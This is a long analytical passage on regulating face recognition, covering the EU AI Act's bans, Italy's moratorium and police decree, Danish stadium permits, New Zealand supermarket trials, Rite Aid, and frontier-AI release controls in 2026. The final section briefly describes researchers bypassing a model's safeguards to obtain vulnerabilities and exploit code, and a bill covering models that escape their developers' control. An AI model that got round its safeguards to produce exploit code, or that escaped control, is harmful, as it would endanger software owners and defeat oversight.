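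In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to remove the exceptions to the ban on real-time identification. It also deleted the wording that limited the ban to law enforcement, so its version would have covered shops and stadiums too. Several national governments wanted more freedom for their police (Magenta, 2026, *EU warns Italy over facial recognition*). In a compromise that December, the governments got the exceptions back, and the ban again applied only to law enforcement. Parliament got bans on scraping, emotion recognition and sorting people by sensitive traits, none of which the Commission had proposed.

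Parliament gave up a simple rule that covered everybody in exchange for a longer list of narrower bans. Shoppers clearly lost protection, because none of the new bans stops a supermarket from running a watchlist of people it photographed itself.

### Italy's moratorium

Italy restricted face recognition before the AI Act existed. In April 2021 its data protection authority blocked SARI Real Time, a police system for spotting wanted people in a crowd. According to Biometric Update's *Real time facial recognition system deployment blocked by Italian data protection authority*, the authority accepted that the system would immediately delete the faces of people who were not suspects, but objected that it would still scan everyone first.

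In December 2021 the Italian parliament adopted a moratorium on video surveillance with face recognition in public places, including private premises open to the public. It was to last until parliament passed a comprehensive law or until the end of 2023, whichever came first. When two municipalities experimented with the technology anyway, the authority warned them to stop, according to Biometric Update's *Italy to limit face biometrics systems use nationwide to police*. Parliament later extended the moratorium to the end of 2025 and then to the end of 2027.

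Italy's national moratorium stops the owner of a cinema or supermarket from installing a face recognition system, according to Rete Diritti Umani Digitali (2026), a coalition of Italian civil society groups. For shops, the moratorium is much clearer than anything in Article 5. Police can still use face recognition on recorded footage if the data protection authority approves, and judicial authorities don't need its approval.

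Italy's latest extension of the moratorium seems to have come too late to avoid a gap. Parliament added it by amendment to Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Legge 27 febbraio 2026, n. 26* (2026), which took effect on March 1, two months after the moratorium's end date. The end date created the same risk of a lapse as in California, but Italy's legislators, unlike California's, renewed the moratorium.

The moratorium also failed to stop the police system at Rome's Olympic Stadium. From 2021 to 2025, whenever the system was on, cameras took seven photos of each person who entered. The system stored them for seven days with the name, date of birth and seat number from the person's ticket. After a crime, an operator could upload a suspect's picture and search the photos of the whole crowd. Rijtano (2026), in *Privacy watchdog halted facial recognition at Rome’s Olympic Stadium*, reconstructed this from inspection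 reports.

The authority had approved a different system for the stadium in 2016, under older law. It first inspected the new one in August 2024, three years after it was installed. In March 2025 Matteo Piantedosi, the interior minister, told the Senate that the system complied with privacy rules. On May 28 the authority told the Interior Ministry that the system had been operating "in the continued absence of an adequate legal basis" and demanded that the ministry suspend it. The ministry switched it off the next day. The ministry refuses to disclose how often the system identified anyone.

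Even with a national ban and a specialized regulator, the country took about four years to stop a face recognition system at one of its best-known stadiums. Reporters in San Francisco did no worse, but once the regulator acted, it could end the practice within a day, which no official body did in San Francisco.

### The decree of August 2026

On June 10, 2026, the Italian government gave preliminary approval to a decree on police use of AI. The decree would give Italy the national law that Article 5 requires for real-time identification. Piantedosi promised that "this won't be a Big Brother," according to The Local's *Italy approves first rules on use of AI by police* (2026).

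The draft text in Camera dei deputati's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026) sets out two procedures for real-time use. To prevent an attack or find a missing person, a senior police officer asks a public prosecutor for approval. To find a suspect, the prosecutor asks a judge. The request must name the people sought, the area and the database. Each approval lasts at most 15 days and can be extended. For preventive searches, the draft also forbids police to use databases built wholly or partly by untargeted scraping, which Article 5 does not prohibit when the database is somebody else's.

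In an emergency, police could start a preventive search after informing the prosecutor by phone. They would have 24 hours to submit a request, and the prosecutor another 24 to decide. A football match or demonstration would be over before then, so the decision could come too late to protect anybody who attended. If the prosecutor refused, police would have to delete the data and could not use the results.

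Most of the controversy concerned Article 10 of the draft, which covered recorded footage. Cameras at places or events with security concerns would have turned every visitor's face into biometric data and kept it for seven days, in case someone committed a crime. Stadium operators and event organizers could have paid for the equipment and lent it to the police for free. The Olympic Stadium had already been doing something similar without a legal basis.

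The data protection authority objected on July 14 that this mass conversion of faces "does not comply" with the AI Act, Rijtano reports. It also considered the description of the places too broad, according to Magenta. The government replied that collecting faces and recognizing them were separate steps, and that recognition would happen only after a crime. At the end of July, a Commission spokesperson asked about Italy said the EU did not want AI to monitor people's daily movements in public places. *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto* (Vinciguerra, 2026) also describes a week of friction between two governing parties, Fratelli d'Italia and Forza Italia.

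The government approved a revised decree on August 4. According to press accounts that Rijtano cites, cameras may still photograph everyone who enters and store the photos for seven days, but police may turn them into templates only after a crime. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that police also need a prosecutor's approval to search recorded footage, which the original draft did not require.

The change to the templates matters less than it may seem, because a computer can create them quickly. If cameras took seven photos of each of the 60,000 people at a match, there would be 420,000 photos. A computer that converts 1,000 photos a second, a plausible rate for one good graphics card, would make the whole crowd searchable in seven minutes. Erie County also restricts this conversion, but it bars shops from ever converting their footage, whereas Italian police may do so after a crime. The prosecutor's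 approval is probably the more valuable safeguard, because it requires someone outside the police to agree.

Police who use real-time identification without approval must delete the data, except for anything they obtained lawfully "on another legal basis." The authority had also asked the government to define this exception, but the approved text only refers to an existing law on police data, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition*. An officer who breaks the rules might therefore be able to keep the images by citing a different legal basis.

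The government had not published the decree by September 9, so it was not yet in force. *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) reported on October 1 that Italy had begun to deploy the technology. Outsiders may struggle to find out how police use it. Rete Diritti Umani Digitali says the authorities have repeatedly cited state secrecy to refuse its requests for information about police face recognition.

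### Hungary and the Pride marches

In March 2025, six weeks after Article 5 took effect, Hungary's parliament passed a law that let police ban Pride marches and identify the participants with face recognition. People who attended a banned march could be fined up to 200,000 forints (about €500).

Real-time identification for this purpose would clearly violate Article 5, because attending a march is not on the Act's list of serious crimes and doesn't carry a four-year sentence. But Hungarian police send still images to a state forensic institute, which compares them with official identity photos. The government could call this a search of recorded images, which Article 5 doesn't prohibit. Civil rights groups argued that the system could return a match quickly enough to count as real-time.

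The Act tries to prevent evasion by counting "limited short delays" as real-time. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) generally treats a delay as significant once the person has probably left the place. Police who searched their photos while the march was still passing would probably break the law, but they could avoid the ban by waiting until the evening, and the marchers would get the same fine. EU data protection rules for police would still apply. They allow police to use biometric data only where strictly necessary, which would be hard to justify for a €500 offense.

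Budapest's city government held the march in June 2025 as a municipal event, and well over 100,000 people came. Police announced in July that they would not fine participants. The law therefore did not prevent a large turnout, but marchers also had no fines to challenge in court.

### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 5 for using face recognition. Regulators have stopped several systems since the ban took effect, including in Rome and Milan, but mostly under data protection law. Czech police also shut down cameras at Prague's airport that had compared travelers with wanted and missing people since 2018. They did so after the country's data protection authority found a violation of privacy rules, according to Biometric Update's *Czechia turns off Prague airport facial recognition system amid legal violations*.

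Article 5 may deter some uses without producing any cases, as when a vendor drops an emotion recognition product because of the ban. Regulators also had years of experience with privacy law before the Act, so when a system violates both laws, it is easier to stop under privacy law. The clearest effect of Article 5 so far is on the Italian decree, which the government changed after the authority and the Commission invoked the Act, though coalition politics may have mattered as much.

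### Does one list hold better than many local bans?

A central list works better against vendors than local bans do. A company that sells emotion recognition to employers can't avoid the EU's ban by moving from Vienna to Prague, whereas a vendor that loses customers in Portland can sell in the next town. But a central list can't solve the problem of enforcement against companies with no property in the EU, as Clearview AI's unpaid European fines show.

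The EU's list is also harder to repeal. It has no end date, and changing it requires the agreement of Parliament and a large majority of national governments, while New Orleans needed only a city council vote. When the EU amended the AI Act in 2026, it delayed many other obligations but kept the existing prohibitions and added the one on deepfake tools. But the list is less than two years old, and Virginia and New Orleans reversed their bans only after pressure had built up from crime or police complaints.

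The advantage is smaller against the police, because each government writes its own exceptions and chooses the authorities that supervise them. Searches can also cross borders, much as they crossed city limits in Texas. Francesco Paolo Micozzi, a lawyer whom Rijtano interviewed, warns that Italian police may already have shared unlawfully collected stadium data with forces elsewhere in Europe. Unlike San Francisco, Italy had a regulator outside the police that could inspect a system and demand its suspension. That power came from data protection law, not from the list of prohibited uses.

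The weakest part of the EU's list of prohibited uses is that it depends on how quickly police identify people. A ban on real-time identification still lets police photograph a whole crowd at a match today and identify people tomorrow. Banning the advance collection of faces would be more effective, because police can't search photos they never stored. It would also deprive them of photos they could use to identify a violent fan after the match.

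## How would a license for each use of face recognition work?

European police need outside approval before they identify people in real time, but a supermarket that wants to scan its customers rarely needs anyone's permission. A use-case license would require the supermarket to get approval too. The fullest design is in *Facial Recognition Technologies in the Wild* (Learned-Miller, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2020), which proposes a US federal office for face recognition modeled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that approves medicines and medical devices.

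### The proposed federal office

The FDA approves a drug for stated uses and requires warnings about the others. It doesn't require the drug to be safe for everybody in all circumstances, a standard even aspirin would fail because it can harm people with stomach ulcers. Learned-Miller and colleagues want to treat face recognition the same way, because no software works for every face, camera and lighting condition. The vendor would write a statement of intended use, and the researchers suggest making any other use of the system illegal.

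The statement should allow a narrower range of conditions than those in which the software works. If tests show that the software recognizes people up to five meters away, for example, the statement might allow its use only up to four. The system should also check its input, so that an operator who submits a blank photo gets a warning instead of a name.

The vendor then has to estimate the harm from proper use, the chance of misuse and the harm from misuse. If p is the share of use that breaks the rules, these combine as

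expected harm = (1 − p) × harm from proper use + p × harm from misuse.

Suppose each proper use does 1 unit of harm, each misuse does 100, and 5% of uses are misuse. The average harm is then about 6 units per use, 5 of which come from misuse. A regulator who examined only proper use would miss most of the harm.

How closely the office examines a system would depend on its risk level:

| Risk | Examples | Likely controls |
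|---|---|---|
| Low | Sorting personal photos; adding digital accessories to a face | Public tests such as NIST's may be enough |
| Medium | Renewing a driver's license; unlocking a phone | Evidence from real conditions; records of errors and harms |
| High | Matching a suspect against a felony database; judging job applicants by their faces | The same, plus approval of each deployment |

Some of these examples don't compare two faces, because the proposal covers any software that analyzes faces.

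The office would first approve a system for a "deployment type," such as use in retail stores, much as the FDA approves a drug for a disease. For high-risk systems, someone would then have to approve each individual deployment, such as one particular store, much as a doctor prescribes the drug to one patient. Police body cameras might also need approval by the affected communities, and training and certification for every officer who uses one.

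After approval, vendors and deployers of medium- and high-risk systems would have to keep statistics on known false matches, misses and harms. If the same errors kept happening, the office could recall the system until the vendor fixed it.

Learned-Miller and colleagues chose not to regulate software libraries directly. A vendor that builds its product on another developer's library would have to prove that the whole product works, so it would have reason to choose a well-tested library. This approach suits free models because the office wouldn't have to trace everyone who has downloaded one. But the proposal mainly concerns products that companies sell, so it is unclear who would apply if a shop's own engineers built a system from free parts.

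### One supermarket system, step by step

Suppose a vendor wants to sell supermarkets a system that alerts staff when someone on a watchlist walks in. The table shows what the system's intended-use statement might contain. The technical limits are invented, but the rules on watchlists and alerts come from Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026), which describes the system in the New Zealand company's own stores.

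| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| People scanned | Everyone who enters |
| People on the watchlist | Adults who assaulted or threatened someone, damaged property, stole high-value goods or broke a trespass notice, and their accomplices |
| Users | Trained and authorized store staff |
| Place | Supermarket entrances in one country |
| Conditions | Indoor lighting, people within four meters of the camera |
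| Image quality | Sharp, nearly frontal pictures |
| Decision supported | Whether to approach someone, after two employees confirm the match |
| Deployment type | Retail watchlist |
| Individual deployments | Each store, by name |
| Prohibited uses | Listing minors, sharing the watchlist with other stores, marketing |

The vendor proposes a risk level, and the office decides. Learned-Miller and colleagues don't classify shop watchlists, but the office would probably put them in the high-risk group, because a wrong match can lead to a public accusation.

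Next, the vendor has to show that the system is accurate enough. The imaginary shop described earlier makes 10 million comparisons a day. To keep false alerts to one every ten days, the software can make only one false match per 100 million comparisons. If a test of n independent comparisons produces no false match, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. The vendor therefore needs 300 million comparisons without an error. Photos of 25,000 different people are enough, since they form

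25,000 × 24,999 ÷ 2 ≈ 312 million pairs,

although the pairs are not fully independent, because each photo appears in many of them. To show the same for women over 70, the vendor would need 25,000 photos of women over 70. For a small ethnic group, there may be no such collection.

If the office's experts are satisfied, they approve the system for supermarkets in general, and each store can then apply to use it. The office checks whether local law allows the system, whether customers can read the signs, whether the data connections are secure and whether the local population resembles the people in the test. The office would refuse a store in Erie County because of the county's ban.

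The office can't expect a store to measure its own error rate first. At one false alert every ten days, a month's trial would produce about three, far too few to show whether some groups get more false alerts than others. The office would have to combine reports from many stores to find out.

It would probably also refuse a chain that wanted 300 stores to share their watchlists. With 300 lists of 500 faces combined, each store would make 3 billion comparisons a day and get 30 false alerts a day instead of one every ten days. A higher threshold would reduce the false alerts, but the system would then miss more people who are on the lists.

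Once a store has its license, some violations would be much easier to discover than others:

| Use outside the license | How it might come to light |
|---|---|
| Staff add a blurred photo to the watchlist | An automatic quality check rejects it |
| Staff add a 15-year-old | The second employee who must approve the entry objects |
| One employee approaches a customer without a second check | The customer complains, if the match was wrong |
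| A manager lowers the threshold | The number of reported alerts jumps |
| Marketing staff use the cameras to find big spenders | A colleague reports it |
| Staff email the watchlist to another shop | Probably nobody finds out |

Error reports also depend on what the store counts as an error. Foodstuffs reported one misidentification in its 2024 trial, plus four cases where staff established a customer's identity after speaking to them. Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial* counts all five as mistaken identity, which seems right, since staff had approached the wrong person each time. Misses are even harder to count, because a banned person whom the software fails to recognize looks like any other shopper.

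### Denmark's football clubs

Denmark has something close to a working license. A private organization needs permission from the data protection authority, Datatilsynet, to identify people by their biometric data on grounds of substantial public interest. In May 2019 it gave permission to Brøndby, a football club near Copenhagen that wanted to keep banned fans out of its stadium. Biometric Update's *Danish football stadium deploys Panasonic facial recognition to improve fan safety* put the average crowd at 14,000 and the watchlist at up to 100 people. With 100 people on the watchlist, the software would make 1.4 million comparisons per game, and would raise one or two false alerts if it wrongly matched one in a million.

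The permit, Datatilsynet's *Tilladelse til behandling af biometriske data ved brug af automatisk ansigtsgenkendelse* (2019), had nine conditions. The club could use the system only at football games in its own stadium, and had to have objective and proportionate grounds for each ban. It could not store the faces of people who didn't match the list, and had to delete data on people who did match right after the game. Other conditions covered signs, encryption and staff access, and required the club to tell the authority if anything in its application changed.

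This is much like an intended-use statement, but none of the nine conditions sets a maximum error rate or requires the club to report mistakes. If the system began to misidentify more fans, the authority might find out only from complaints.

The authority has since expanded the permission. In November 2022 Brøndby asked to use a mobile system at away matches, because banned fans were getting into other stadiums and causing trouble. It also asked to add people to its watchlist from security footage, because stewards often couldn't safely seize an offender in a crowd. The authority agreed to both in June 2023 (Datatilsynet, *Brøndby IF har fået lov til udvidet brug af ansigtsgenkendelse*, 2023). It reasoned that the system would scan few of the home team's supporters, if any.

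F.C. Copenhagen later got a permission that covered the club instead of the venue, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition OK for FC Copenhagen football matches at home and away*. Viaplay's *Superligaklubber får grønt lys til ansigtsgenkendelse* reports that in 2025 the authority extended permission to all 12 clubs in the top division, but refused the second division because face recognition there was not necessary for a substantial public interest. The software would presumably have been just as accurate in the second division, so the authority was judging how much the clubs needed it.

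Chambers and Partners' *Sports Law 2026* (2026) notes that the general permission covered only the 2025/2026 season. By February 2026, every stadium in the top division had the system, and new legislation allowed clubs to share images of troublemakers, according to Divisionsforeningen's *Ansigtsgenkendelse implementeres på alle stadioner i 3F Superliga* (2026). If each of the 12 clubs had 100 people on its list and shared the full list, the system would produce about 17 false alerts per match with a crowd of 14,000, at the same error rate as before.

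There is little evidence on how well the system works. Viaplay reports that, according to F.C. Copenhagen, the system led to the discovery of 44 people who broke the stadium's rules in the first half of 2025. That figure doesn't show how many fans the club stopped by mistake, or how many of the 44 its stewards would have caught without it.

### New Zealand's supermarkets

New Zealand has better evidence but no license for face recognition. Its privacy regulator, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner, had recommended the Foodstuffs trial. The finding that the trial was lawful applied only to the trial and its safeguards, and the regulator said Foodstuffs would have to make further improvements before using the system permanently or in more stores. Warner quotes the regulator's warning in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that the result was "not a green light" for other shops.

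An independent evaluator estimated that the trial prevented about 115 serious incidents, such as assaults, and reduced serious harm by 16%. That is roughly one incident prevented for every two million face scans. Foodstuffs North Island reports that by early July 2026 the estimate had reached 369 incidents, with serious harmful behavior down 13% and shoplifting down 23%. These figures depend on how well the evaluator predicted what would have happened without the cameras, but they are much more informative than a count of people caught.

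The trial also led Foodstuffs to raise its threshold from 90% to 93%, slightly above the 92.5% that the regulator recommended. The company calls this an "accuracy level," but it appears to be a minimum similarity score, not the share of alerts that are correct.

The regulator was less sure about bias. It couldn't be completely confident about the technology's effects on Māori and Pacific people, because the technology was developed overseas and lacked training data for New Zealand's population (Office of the Privacy Commissioner, *FRT Inquiry*, 2025). It relied on human checks to deal with the remaining risk. Under the American proposal, the vendor would have had to test the software on these groups before any store could use it.

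The regulator has since issued general rules, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025* (2025). They have applied to new systems since November 2025 and to existing ones since August 2026. Before a business collects biometric data, it must establish that:

- the system achieves a lawful purpose;
- no alternative with less privacy risk would work as well;
- it has put reasonable safeguards in place;
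- the system is proportionate to its likely effects on people, including its cultural effects on Māori.

A benefit to the business itself must outweigh the privacy risk "to a substantial degree," while a public benefit only has to outweigh it. A business that can't yet show that a system is necessary may run a trial for up to six months and extend it once by up to six more.

A licensing office would ask these questions too, but here the business answers them itself and doesn't need approval. Foodstuffs concluded that its own system was necessary and proportionate, but it published its reasoning, so critics can dispute specific claims and the regulator can investigate if those claims turn out to be wrong.

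### Stepping in afterwards: Rite Aid and the British plan

The Rite Aid case shows what can happen when nobody has to approve a system in advance. The FTC alleged that the pharmacy chain used face recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 without telling customers. Its watchlist contained tens of thousands of images, many of poor quality and some from employees' phones or news stories. The system produced thousands of false matches, including some with people whom Rite Aid had listed for something they did thousands of miles away. Employees followed, searched and publicly accused innocent shoppers. False matches were more common in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighborhoods.

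A licensing office could have caught much of this before the system went live. According to the complaint, Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy or asked whether its vendors had. It also had no rule that kept out poor images and no procedure for tracking false matches.

The FTC's order of December 2023 prohibited Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them. If the company later uses a similar biometric system, it must notify the people it adds to a watchlist, answer complaints in writing and stop if it can't control the risks. These conditions are much like those of a license, but they came more than a decade after Rite Aid began using the technology and apply only to that company. Other chains may have learned from the case, but they can still install the same software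 without permission.

Britain plans to give a regulator stronger powers to intervene. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced on November 4, 2026 a new watchdog that could seek a court injunction to stop a police force from using face recognition if the force broke the rules. Police could use the technology only if they believed wanted people might be in the area, and someone independent would have to test it for bias. The framework would also cover other public bodies, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). Shops and other businesses that use face recognition against crime would get a separate legal code.

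San Francisco has no official body with such a power. But an injunction comes after the police have broken the rules, and the UK government's plan doesn't mention a license for each deployment. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He also asked who would decide whether individual applications are effective and acceptable, and how anyone would enforce the code for businesses. A licensing office would decide on individual applications. The government had not yet put the bill before Parliament when he wrote.

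### Objections to licensing

Licensing is slow and expensive. The Danish league applied in October 2024 and got an answer in September 2025. F.C. Copenhagen invested in the technology in 2023 and 2024 but did not use it until 2025. Waiting can also hurt people. If the estimate for the Foodstuffs trial is right, a year's delay in those 25 stores would mean about 200 additional serious incidents.

Learned-Miller and colleagues propose saving time by exempting low-risk systems from much of the process and comparing each new product with similar ones already approved. Companies would help pay for the reviews through fees, as they do at the FDA. But each store would still need its own review. If a reviewer needed five working days for each, the more than 300 supermarkets in the Foodstuffs group would take one person about seven years. Denmark reduced its workload by giving all 12 clubs one general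 permission. An American office would be tempted to do the same for supermarket chains, but it would then be unable to check each store.

The fees also raise the worry that the industry would come to control the office. Vendors would write the intended-use statements, propose the risk levels, supply the test results and pay part of the cost. Each approval would also make the next similar product easier to approve. The proposal calls for an office independent of industry, with enough expertise to challenge vendors' claims, but many of its experts would probably come from those vendors. The Danish authority shows that a regulator can refuse, though in the top division it has repeatedly extended what it first allowed. Publishing test results and error reports would make the office harder for the industry to control, because outsiders could check its decisions.

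Some critics object that licensing a use of face recognition makes it respectable. Jesper Lund of the IT-Political Association of Denmark told NPR that the authority should never have allowed Brøndby's system. He considers face recognition disproportionate for enforcing stadium bans and fears that one system will lead to the next, as has since happened in Danish football. Approval also makes good publicity. The Danish league points out in its announcement that the authority approved the technology, and Foodstuffs quotes the New Zealand regulator's praise for the trial's results. In *FTC Targets Rite Aid’s Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium*, the privacy group EPIC welcomes the safeguards in the Rite Aid order but still wants to ban face recognition altogether.

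Lund and EPIC have a good argument against licensing uses that should be banned. The argument is weaker where the alternative is no rule at all, because people also get used to unlicensed systems. Licensing also doesn't rule out bans, and Learned-Miller and colleagues want both, with bans "where deemed appropriate."

A harder objection to answer is that the FDA is the wrong model for judging whether a use is necessary. A patient gets most of a drug's benefit and risk and can usually refuse it, whereas a shopper who walks past a camera risks a false accusation while much of the benefit goes to the shop and its staff. Learned-Miller and colleagues want the office to consider privacy and civil rights, but a vendor would still mainly have to show that its product is safe and effective for its stated purpose. Madison Square Garden's system might pass that test, because critics object to its purpose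 rather than its accuracy.

Safeguards can also weaken the case that a system is necessary. At Foodstuffs' sister company on the South Island, six of the ten worst offenders were under 18, according to Biometric Update's *Foodstuffs releases privacy assessment for FRT trial in NZ grocery stores*, but minors can't be put on the watchlist. A regulator should therefore judge the benefit of the system a store is allowed to run, which may be much smaller than the benefit the vendor advertises.

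Engineers can measure how often software makes mistakes, but they have no special authority to decide whether preventing one assault justifies two million face scans. New Zealand lets the business make that decision first, while Denmark leaves it to the data protection authority. A legislature could settle more of it in advance by listing the purposes the office may license, much as the EU does for real-time searches by police. The list might include preventing violence in shops but not keeping out lawyers who are suing the owner.

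## What does use-by-use licensing teach about permits for frontier AI?

A licensing office for face recognition could approve a stadium's system and refuse a supermarket's, because each applicant would name one purpose. People use the same frontier AI model to write software, plan a diet and translate a contract, so it has no single purpose. No American law requires a permit to release such a model, but in June 2026 the federal government took one company's newest models offline and delayed another's.

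### The restrictions of June 2026

On June 2 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order about AI models with advanced hacking abilities. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers would let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would use a classified test to decide which models were capable enough to be covered.

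Tech Policy Press reports that some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI," a comparison Learned-Miller and colleagues also made for face recognition. But the order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) took this clause as confirmation that the administration wanted a voluntary approach.

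A week later, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of organizations, for defending their own and others' software.

On June 12 the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either version, including those living in the United States and the company's own employees. It relied on export controls, which normally limit what companies sell or send to other countries. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both versions for everybody. Clearview AI had a similar problem in Illinois, where it could not tell which of its photos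 showed the state's residents.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Their technique got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities in tests, and that every model the company tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could also write the exploit code. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the government's letter contained nothing to compare these results with.

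Fortune reported that the Commerce Department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos again on June 26. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) to block the reported technique and had promised the government earlier access to future models.

OpenAI's case went more smoothly. Two White House offices asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed and began the release on June 26 with around 20 companies, according to Axios. It released the model broadly on July 9. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making "this kind of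 government access process" the long-term default.

### Was this licensing?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government was in effect licensing frontier models. The government decided what standard the models had to meet, who could have them early and when the public could. The think tank opposes the administration on most things, but the events support its argument here. OpenAI called its delay voluntary and may have agreed to it anyway, but the request came less than two weeks after the government took a competitor's product offline in an evening.

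Even so, a face recognition license would give an applicant several things that Anthropic and OpenAI lacked. The Danish football club Brøndby knew which authority to apply to and got a public permit with nine conditions. The American government reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it, so outsiders can't tell what a developer must do to satisfy the government or which later models it has delayed.

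The administration has since added a second voluntary arrangement, an accord with six companies that it announced on September 29 alongside another executive order (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In early December, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*), so a company could release a model over its auditor's objections.

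### Who could stop a release

Both companies wanted clearer rules after June. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts." OpenAI said it was working with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases" under the June order. Such a process depends on the president in office, while a statute would also bind the next one.

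Members of Congress have proposed several statutes. Their designs differ mainly in who can stop a release, and on what grounds.

| Design | Status in early December 2026 | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Draft of June, since replaced by the FRONTIER Act | A court, if a state or federal attorney general asks |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Introduced in the House, since revised | The Commerce Secretary, if a catastrophe is imminent |
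| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate | A new regulator, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in the House | The Commerce Secretary, if the model seems unacceptably dangerous |
| California's frontier law | In force since January | Nobody in advance |
| EU AI Act | In force | The European Commission, by ordering a restriction or withdrawal |

The first two rely on independent verification organizations, which are private auditors that the government would license. Under the Great American AI Act draft, these auditors would report at least twice a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, explains that an attorney general could go to court if an auditor found a product too dangerous to release.

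The July version of the FRONTIER Act places more duties on larger developers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Everyone who trains a model above the bill's computing threshold must publish a report when releasing it and tell the government about serious incidents. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. The largest, with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, must give a licensed auditor continuous access. If the auditor concludes that a catastrophe is imminent, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary.

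The FRONTIER Act requires a license for the auditor but not for the model, so a developer may release a model unless the government finds a reason to stop it. Under the MONITOR Act, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a developer would need approval first. The difference matters most when nobody is sure how dangerous a model is. The FRONTIER Act leaves the public exposed to the risk while the government looks for evidence, whereas the MONITOR Act makes the developer wait for approval.

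California's law on frontier models already requires large companies to report their safety standards and catastrophic risks, as Faegre Drinker's *California’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments* (2025) explains, but they don't need anyone's approval. The summary of the FRONTIER Act treats New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as closely related laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding new duties on the same subjects, but none of the three bills now before Congress would override stronger state laws.

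The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models as well as prohibiting certain uses. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American bill's threshold, poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Developers don't need permission to release these models, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them or order them to restrict or withdraw a model.

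### Writing a license for a model with many uses

It would be hard to write a statement of intended use for Fable 5. The statement could reasonably include "finding and fixing flaws in software", but by Anthropic's account, the technique that led to the June order consisted mostly of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. A bank's security staff make the same request as a thief who has copied the bank's code. The statement would have to specify whose code a user may submit, and the model usually can't check who owns the code.

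The FRONTIER Act therefore lists the outcomes to prevent instead of the uses to allow. It covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction or a cyberweapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. Other laws still apply to anything else.

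A list like this leaves out most of the harms that a face recognition license is meant to prevent. If software errors led a shop to wrongly accuse ten customers a day for a decade, it would make about 36,500 false accusations, but no single incident would come near the bill's limits. A frontier permit can't replace rules on particular uses, and the July bill expressly lets states keep such rules for deployers and users. A hospital that wanted to use a model to read X-rays would still need someone to decide whether the model was accurate enough for that job.

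### Regulating the component

Learned-Miller and colleagues would leave software libraries unregulated, which makes sense because a face recognition model does little harm until somebody adds cameras, a gallery of faces and staff. With a frontier model, someone who wants help with a cyberattack may need only an account. A regulator who waits for a finished product may have nothing to examine, so proposals for regulating frontier AI begin with the model itself.

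The EU tries to regulate both AI models and their uses. A model's developer must give technical information to companies that build products on it, and those companies have separate duties if the product is high-risk. This fits how responsibility is split, because the developer knows how the model was trained, while a hospital or bank using the product knows what decisions it will support.

In June, the American government also went beyond regulating the component, perhaps without planning to. Fable and Mythos shared an underlying model but had different safeguards and customers. Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, came back first because the government could approve a list of organizations that would use it for defense. This approval was close to a use-case license, since it had a stated purpose and named deployers. The preview of GPT-5.6 also went to a short list of partners whose names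 the government knew.

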